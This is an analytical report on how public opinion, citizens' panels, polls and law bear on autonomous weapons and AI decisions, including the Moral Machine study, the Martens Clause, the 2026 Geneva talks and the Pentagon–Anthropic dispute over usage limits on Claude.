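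Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, helped organise the forum described in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026). Academics and civil society groups vetted the briefings for balance, but even an accurate briefing can narrow the debate. The guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them, so a participant who thought companies shouldn't build such agents at all would have had to challenge the premise.

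For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults arguments to read but no chance to discuss them. Five arguments supported and five opposed a proposal that AI must pass tests before it makes decisions with significant effects on people, for instance about loans, benefits or medical coverage. A majority found each of the ten convincing. An argument for the proposal, citing a case in which software wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud, convinced 84%. An argument against it, warning that officials would build their own biases into the tests, convinced 69%, so at least half found both convincing. In the end, 79% favoured the proposal.

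Respondents apparently did not just agree with the last argument they read, since that argument was against the proposal. But the supporting arguments were more vivid. They described people who had lost their homes or been denied treatment, while the opposing arguments were mostly about innovation, markets and bureaucracy. The survey also had no group that answered without reading the arguments, so nobody can tell how much the arguments changed people's answers.

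### Panels and decisions to kill

No citizens' panel of 2025 or 2026 appears to have considered whether machines should be allowed to decide to kill. The nearest recent cases concern civilian decisions. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026), for instance, a jury of Brussels residents discussed an AI system that distributes electricity during shortages. The British focus groups discussed weapons, but for an hour and without expert witnesses.

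The discussions and the experiments had similar results on human control. The British groups and the forum on AI agents both wanted a person to approve serious actions, and most people who could choose a doctor advised by a computer did so. Of the 36 English jurors, 31 chose an unexplained automated system for strokes, but they had no option that combined AI with a human. Americans in the Quinnipiac poll did have that option, and hardly any of them would rely on AI alone to read a scan.

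The drone experiment and the British focus groups differ most on accountability, which seemed to play little part in the experiment but came up repeatedly in the groups. One participant's question about who would be to blame can prompt the others to think about it, so focus groups may exaggerate how much the issue matters to people answering a questionnaire alone. They may also be a better guide to a public debate, in which people hear one another's questions. Still, the English jurors raised accountability only in the two health scenarios, not in recruitment or criminal justice.

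It is hard to guess what a jury would decide about autonomous weapons, because the English jurors' reasons could support different decisions. If jurors saw an air strike the way they saw a stroke, as an emergency in which a mistake can kill, they might choose the most accurate machine and not ask for an explanation. If they saw it as a judgment about a person, like predicting a crime, they might doubt that a machine can tell who is a fighter. Their decision could depend heavily on whether they first heard from a soldier whom such a weapon had protected or from the family of someone it had killed by mistake. Organisers could test this by running several juries with the same experts and witnesses but changing the order in which the witnesses speak.

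## What the evidence means for democratic legitimacy

Even a well-run citizens' jury shows only what its members think about autonomous weapons. Whether a government should act on their view is a question of legitimacy, which can be perceived or normative. Perceived legitimacy, which Waldman and Martin measured with their slider, is the belief that a decision or decision-maker has the right to be obeyed or accepted. Normative legitimacy is actually having that right, whatever people believe. Surveys can't measure normative legitimacy, because establishing it takes an argument about rights, procedures and consequences.

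A decision can be legitimate without being seen as legitimate, or the reverse. In the American court experiments, a judge's cursory review won acceptance for an algorithm's rulings, though such a review may not make them any better. A welfare office could test its software carefully and hear every appeal, and the public might still distrust it because of a scandal elsewhere. Officials have reasons to care about both actual and perceived legitimacy. People who think a decision is illegitimate may ignore it, sue or refuse to serve, and their objections may reveal real faults. But officials who want only acceptance can often get it by reassuring people without changing anything.

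### From opinion to policy

Campaigners for and against autonomous weapons often move straight from a poll to a policy. Spelled out, their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A democracy kills in its people's name, so it may use only methods that the people have authorised or would authorise.
2. Surveys reveal what the people would authorise.
3. Policy on machines that kill should therefore follow surveys.

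The claim about authorisation has some merit, because citizens pay for the weapons and some of them have to fight. But it makes public approval necessary for using a weapon, not sufficient, since approval answers only the objection that the public did not authorise it.

Majorities sometimes approve of grave wrongs. In an experiment published in 2017 by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, Americans read about a war with Iran and chose between a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers and a nuclear attack on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians. Most preferred the nuclear attack. Deliberately bombing a city's population to force a surrender is a war crime, however many people approve of it. But Allison and colleagues cite research by Dill and Schubiger, who found that people's preferences in wartime often match legal principles, such as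 distinguishing fighters from civilians, even when nobody mentions the law.

The people most affected by an air strike usually have no vote in the country that launches it. Some democratic theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, and by that standard a poll of Americans about drones over Nigeria leaves out the people with the most at stake. Voters may consider foreign civilians' interests, but that doesn't give those civilians a say. Allison and colleagues describe earlier work which found that expected civilian deaths lower Americans' support for military action, even when the civilians are North Korean.

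People abroad who could be hit by a weapon have no vote on its use, which undermines public approval of the weapon more than public refusal of it. Citizens can give up a weapon on their own behalf, but they cannot accept the risk of a mistaken strike on behalf of a village abroad. Refusal can also harm the village, however, if the pilots sent instead make more mistakes than the weapon would have.

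Survey answers are also an uncertain guide to what people would authorise. Gallup's respondents leaned against developing autonomous weapons, but leaned in favour if other nations did so first. Both answers could be sincere, and a law could follow both by allowing development only after another nation has begun. But a pollster could add many other conditions, about civilian deaths, cost or a treaty, and each might produce a different majority. Organisations with a stake in the answer often choose the conditions, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots did for the later Ipsos surveys. Their sponsorship does not make the figures false, but they can leave out questions.

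Saying what one would authorise is also different from authorising it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, because only actual agreement binds people. A survey respondent who clicks "support" gives nobody any power, has no duty to read the evidence first, and can give inconsistent answers. In Morning Consult's March poll, some people said both that lethal decisions need human judgment and that a weapon may make them alone. A parliament that passed both rules would have to specify when each applies.

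Despite these objections, the finding that the public wants a person to make the final decision to kill probably doesn't depend on any one questionnaire, because polls with different sponsors, samples and wordings agree on it. An elected government may still decide otherwise, but it should then give the public its reasons.

### The Moral Machine and the German rule

The largest collection of public judgments about machines and death comes from the Moral Machine, a website that MIT researchers opened in 2016. Visitors saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose whether it would stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups differed in number, age, sex, fitness, social status and other features.

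In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed about 40 million choices from 233 countries and territories. Participants most strongly favoured sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. When the groups differed in age, participants spared the younger one about three times in four. They also tended to spare women, fit people and people of higher social status.

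A year before the article appeared, an ethics commission appointed by the German government had ruled out most of these distinctions. It said that in an unavoidable accident, a driverless car must not choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission put human life above animals and property, and it thought programming a car to reduce the number of injuries could be justified. It agreed with the website's visitors about animals, agreed in part about numbers, and rejected their preference for the young. Germany's parliament wrote the ban on weighing personal characteristics into road traffic law in 2021.

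The Moral Machine results only weakly support the objection that a few experts overruled millions of people, because the website's visitors selected themselves and tended to be young, male and educated. Collecting forty million choices made sampling error tiny but did not correct for this self-selection. The website also gave visitors no way to say that the car should ignore age or sex. When Bigman and Gray offered that option, in a reply published in 2020, people preferred the car to treat human lives equally.

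The commission's rule could be right even if a perfectly representative survey had favoured sparing the young. An old person has the same claim not to be killed as a young one, and equal rights are most needed when a majority would override them. Germany's constitutional court applied similar reasoning in 2006, when it relied partly on human dignity to strike down a law that would have let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners with passengers on board.

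Awad and colleagues argued that a government that gives children no special protection must be ready to explain why, and to face public anger when a car spares an adult instead of a child. They did not ask governments to copy the visitors' choices. On this view, public opinion affects how a government justifies a rule more than it affects the rule itself. The same limit applies to weapons. Even if most people surveyed would let a drone treat every man of fighting age as a fighter, using it that way would be unlawful, because the laws of war require an army to tell fighters from civilians.

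### The Martens Clause

Campaigners cite the Martens Clause as a legal argument for giving public opinion weight in decisions about weapons. The clause is named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899, where governments could not agree on the status of civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. As a compromise, it preserved some protection for people in cases the treaty did not cover. The original version referred to the "requirements of the public conscience". Human Rights Watch (2018) quotes the 1977 version, which refers to the "dictates of public conscience" alongside established custom and the principles of humanity.

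No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so Human Rights Watch argues that the Martens Clause applies to them. In a 2012 report, it wrote that many people find the idea of machines deciding to kill "shocking and unacceptable", and that states should consider this when deciding what the public conscience dictates. Carpenter noted on openDemocracy that the organisation had cited only anecdotes, and offered the 2013 poll as better evidence, but acknowledged that the clause probably refers to world opinion, which a survey of Americans can't measure. Ipsos later surveyed people in other countries, which partly filled that gap.

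Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the Martens Clause. In a 2017 post for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Robert Sparrow described two readings. The narrow reading is that the clause only confirms that customary international law still applies to states that sign a treaty. The broad reading, which human rights organisations have often preferred, is that the principles of humanity and the public conscience are themselves sources of law and can support a ban on a practice that no treaty mentions. Human Rights Watch adds that the clause may be a tool for interpreting other rules.

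If the narrow reading is correct, a poll has no direct legal effect. Customary law comes from what states do in the belief that the law requires it, and several powerful states are developing these weapons. If the clause is a tool of interpretation, public conscience might matter where a rule is vague, such as the rule on how much care an attacker must take to spare civilians. Only the broad reading would let public opposition help make a weapon unlawful, and lawyers would still have to agree on how to recognise a public conscience.

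A poll may not be the way to measure public conscience. Carpenter and Horowitz disagreed over whether questions about a weapon's usefulness measure conscience. Asaro has argued that conscience is more explicitly moral than opinion and that societies work it out through reflection and public debate. On that view, the opposition in the Ipsos surveys is at most one piece of evidence, along with what religious leaders, soldiers, scientists and parliaments have said.

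On the broad reading, moral arguments can count as well as the number of people who hold a view, as Sparrow's title, *Ethics as a source of law*, suggests. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow argued that sending a machine to kill people fails to respect their humanity, and that social conventions partly settle what counts as disrespect, as they do for the treatment of corpses. If so, widespread revulsion is evidence that such a convention exists. But conventions can change, and this one may be weaker than campaigners assume. Most of the Americans whom Rosendorf and colleagues asked about dignity saw no difference between being killed by a computer program and being killed by a remote pilot.

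Campaigners who rely on polls must also account for results that go against them, such as the Indian majority in favour of autonomous weapons. That majority makes it harder to argue that humanity's conscience requires a ban, although it cannot make an unlawful weapon lawful, because the Martens Clause only adds protection.

### The talks in Geneva

By the end of 2026, thirteen years of discussion at the United Nations had produced no binding rules on autonomous weapons. The latest round ended in Geneva on November 21. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons, and that a group of government experts will report back in 2028. The decision does not say that the instrument will be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots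 agree to more talks* (2026) describes the agreement as watered down after opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

The convention's members decide by consensus, which let Russia block formal negotiations all week. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, as Stanciuc reports. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. Countries that favoured strict rules, such as Austria and Brazil, softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

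Some of these governments took positions that seem to contradict public opinion at home. Most Japanese respondents in the last Ipsos survey, for example, opposed autonomous weapons. But Ipsos asked about using the weapons, not about a treaty, and a person can oppose their use and still fear a treaty that an enemy would break. The consensus rule also lets one government block what all the others support, so the outcome is a poor measure of what people in 128 countries want.

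### Whether opinion moves leaders and officers

Experiments on officials, including three that Allison and colleagues summarise, suggest that public opinion can influence them. Chu and Recchia (2022) found that seeing public opinion data changed British members of Parliament's views on international issues. Lin-Greenberg (2021) found that public resistance makes military officers wary of recommending force. Smetana and colleagues (2025) found that public preferences can affect policymakers' willingness to support the use of nuclear weapons.

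These were survey experiments, so they show what officials say when they read about public opinion, without the pressure of allies, budgets or a real war. None was about autonomous weapons. Still, people who commission polls have reason to be careful, because a badly worded question could influence the officials who read the result. Public opinion can influence leaders in either direction, and support for a weapon may make them less restrained.

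Responding to voters is part of a politician's job, but it is less clear how far military officers should do so. Officers can usefully warn ministers that the public will not support an attack, but an officer who stops recommending attacks because voters would dislike them is making a political judgment that belongs to elected leaders.

Leaders also shape the opinions they later cite. Allison and colleagues note that after the Biden administration decided to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, a plurality of Democrats backed the decision and a majority of Republicans opposed it. The munitions are equally dangerous to civilians whichever party sends them, so many people were probably following their party. A poll taken after a president has campaigned for a weapon is therefore weaker evidence of independent public consent than one taken before.

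### The Pentagon against Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who may set limits on military AI. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. Military users had looser contract terms than ordinary customers, but those terms always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

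In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. A better model could overcome that objection. Anthropic was also concerned that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company also said that removing the limits would contradict its values.

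Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had other suppliers and would never let them veto its decisions. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not give in by February 27. That label lets the government exclude a company as a potential source of sabotage or spying. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide such access. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company and formally designated it a supply chain risk in early March.

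Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and two courts reviewed the designations. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, denied it a hearing beforehand, and misapplied the law on supply chain risks. Officials had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a threat, and they kept negotiating a contract afterwards. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

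On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law in this case covers the risk that anyone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and that the majority held that good intentions make no difference. Anthropic has no remote off switch, but it shapes each new version of Claude through training. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

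Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" means deliberate subversion and deceit, and that Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label, Bot Mutiny reports.

The two rulings conflict more over the government's motive than over the statutes. The appeals court said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the other law, which defines the risk more narrowly. But Lin found that officials had acted to punish criticism, while the appeals court found that they acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it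 as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Neither court decided whether a machine may choose human targets, so even a final judgment could leave that question to the people who write the next contract.

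### What Americans said about who should set the limits

Morning Consult polled people for ITIF on February 25, the day before Anthropic refused. Two-thirds said that technology companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even if the government wants to use them differently. When asked to weigh companies' freedom against military needs, 53% would let AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29% would require them to give the military full access.

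At least 14% of the sample must have said that companies have a responsibility to set limits but did not choose to let companies set them. Some of these people may have been thinking of a duty to build safe products or warn customers, which is compatible with letting the government make the final decision.

Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters online on March 8–12, after the Pentagon's designation. Asked about a company that objects to some military uses of its software, 42% said the company should have the right to decide regardless of what the military wants, 23% wanted the two sides to compromise, and 17% said the military should be able to use any important American technology. In the dispute, 47% sided with Anthropic, 31% sided with Hegseth, and 21% were not sure. Voters from military families also leaned toward Anthropic, by 44% to 35%.

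The parties were close together on the general question and far apart on the dispute.

| Statement or position | Poll | All (%) | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies have a responsibility to set limits | ITIF, February | 67 | 73 | 65 |
| Companies may restrict uses such as autonomous weapons | ITIF, February | 53 | 58 | 43 |
| Penalising Anthropic is overreach (people aware of the dispute) | ITIF, February | 50 | 57 | 39 |
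| Sides with Anthropic against Hegseth | Change Research, March | 47 | 78 | 14 |

The gap between the parties grows from eight points to 64. The last question named a member of a Republican cabinet, which probably led many people to answer as partisans. But the samples also differed, and between the two polls Trump had attacked Anthropic as a "radical left" company and the war with Iran had begun. We can't tell from these figures how much each of these mattered. Lobbyists on either side could therefore truthfully cite Republican opinion, using the 65% to argue for company limits or the 14% to argue against them.

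People can also support Anthropic's limits without trusting Anthropic. When Morning Consult asked whom people trust most on AI decisions, 14% chose AI companies, 14% the military, and 22% an independent scientific or ethics board, while 25% were not sure. Some of the 53% who would let companies restrict autonomous weapons may want a restriction and not much mind who imposes it. A pollster could check by asking whether a company may sell AI for autonomous weapons when the government wants to forbid it. If support for the company's freedom fell sharply, people had been answering about the weapons rather than about who should decide.

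The questions about military access also left out Congress, so respondents had to choose mainly between a company and the military. Voters who rejected Change Research's options often called for congressional oversight in their own words. One wanted Congress to decide when and how the government can use AI companies' technology.

### The company, the executive or the legislature

Anthropic's case for its limits is that its engineers have seen how the model fails, and that a free society lets people refuse to help with what they believe is wrong. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from the engineers' experience, not from second-guessing military operations. But nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and they can loosen their limits under commercial or political pressure, as they did with most of them during the negotiations. A rival can also sell the same capability without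 limits. One voter told Change Research that the limits were like a fork maker forbidding customers to use its forks right-handed. The comparison is weak because the model's mistakes can kill people, but the voter had a point, since a supplier with enough leverage could acquire a say in foreign policy.

The executive can claim democratic legitimacy because voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces and answers for their failures. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Commanders can hardly check during a battle whether a contract permits each strike.

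The weak point in this case is the word "lawful". The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon wrote itself, and the executive can rewrite it, so a promise to obey it adds little restraint. Voters also choose a president for many reasons, so an election victory is weak evidence that they authorised a particular kind of weapon. Secrecy then makes it hard for them to judge the results at the next election.

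Congress has the best claim to set general limits. The US Constitution gives it the power to make rules for the armed forces, its members vote in public, and they also represent people who voted against the president. A statute would bind every supplier, so the Pentagon could not escape a limit by changing vendors, and no company could drop the limit to win a contract. But having the right to decide doesn't guarantee good decisions. Members of Congress know less about the models than engineers do, and may follow their party as readily as voters do. Congress can also fail to act, which leaves the matter to contracts and lawsuits. A company's refusal can then bring the disagreement into the open, but it cannot settle it for the country.

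### Giving public opinion a proper role

Public opinion has real influence over legislation because voters can remove the people who write it. Polls can help lawmakers find common ground, such as the wish in both parties for a human to make the final decision on lethal force. But a law that only required a person's approval would meet that wish and might change little, because an officer could approve a target after a few seconds. Lawmakers would have to decide what the officer must know, how much time the officer needs, and whether defences on ships may fire without approval. Pollsters have rarely asked about these details, and most respondents would have no basis for an answer.

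A citizens' panel could work through these questions with expert help, as the English juries did for health and justice. Because its members are not elected, the panel should advise rather than decide. In Ireland, for example, a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitution on abortion in 2017, parliament put the question to a referendum, and voters approved the change in 2018. For autonomous weapons, a parliament could require the defence ministry to respond publicly to a panel's recommendations. The organisers could also invite people who have lived under drone attacks, so that some of those without a vote are heard.

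In the drone experiment, most people accepted the machine once they read that it made fewer mistakes, but armies have not published comparable figures for real weapons. A government that wants to rely on support that depends on accuracy should let an independent inspector count the errors and publish them by type of weapon and setting. Armies will object that an enemy could learn a weapon's weaknesses from the figures. Publishing totals after a delay would reduce this risk, and a parliamentary committee could see the rest in private. Even a low error rate would not meet the objection of people who think a machine must never decide to kill.

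Someone also has to answer for the mistakes that remain. People seem to blame an operator less as a machine gains autonomy, so public anger may not be enough to start an investigation. A law could make armies record, before each deployment, which official certified the weapon and which officer chose the area, the permitted targets and the limits on harm to civilians. If the record named only the person watching the screen, that person would be blamed for decisions they had little control over. For a strike like the one on the school in Minab, the record would also have to name who was responsible for keeping the target data up to date.
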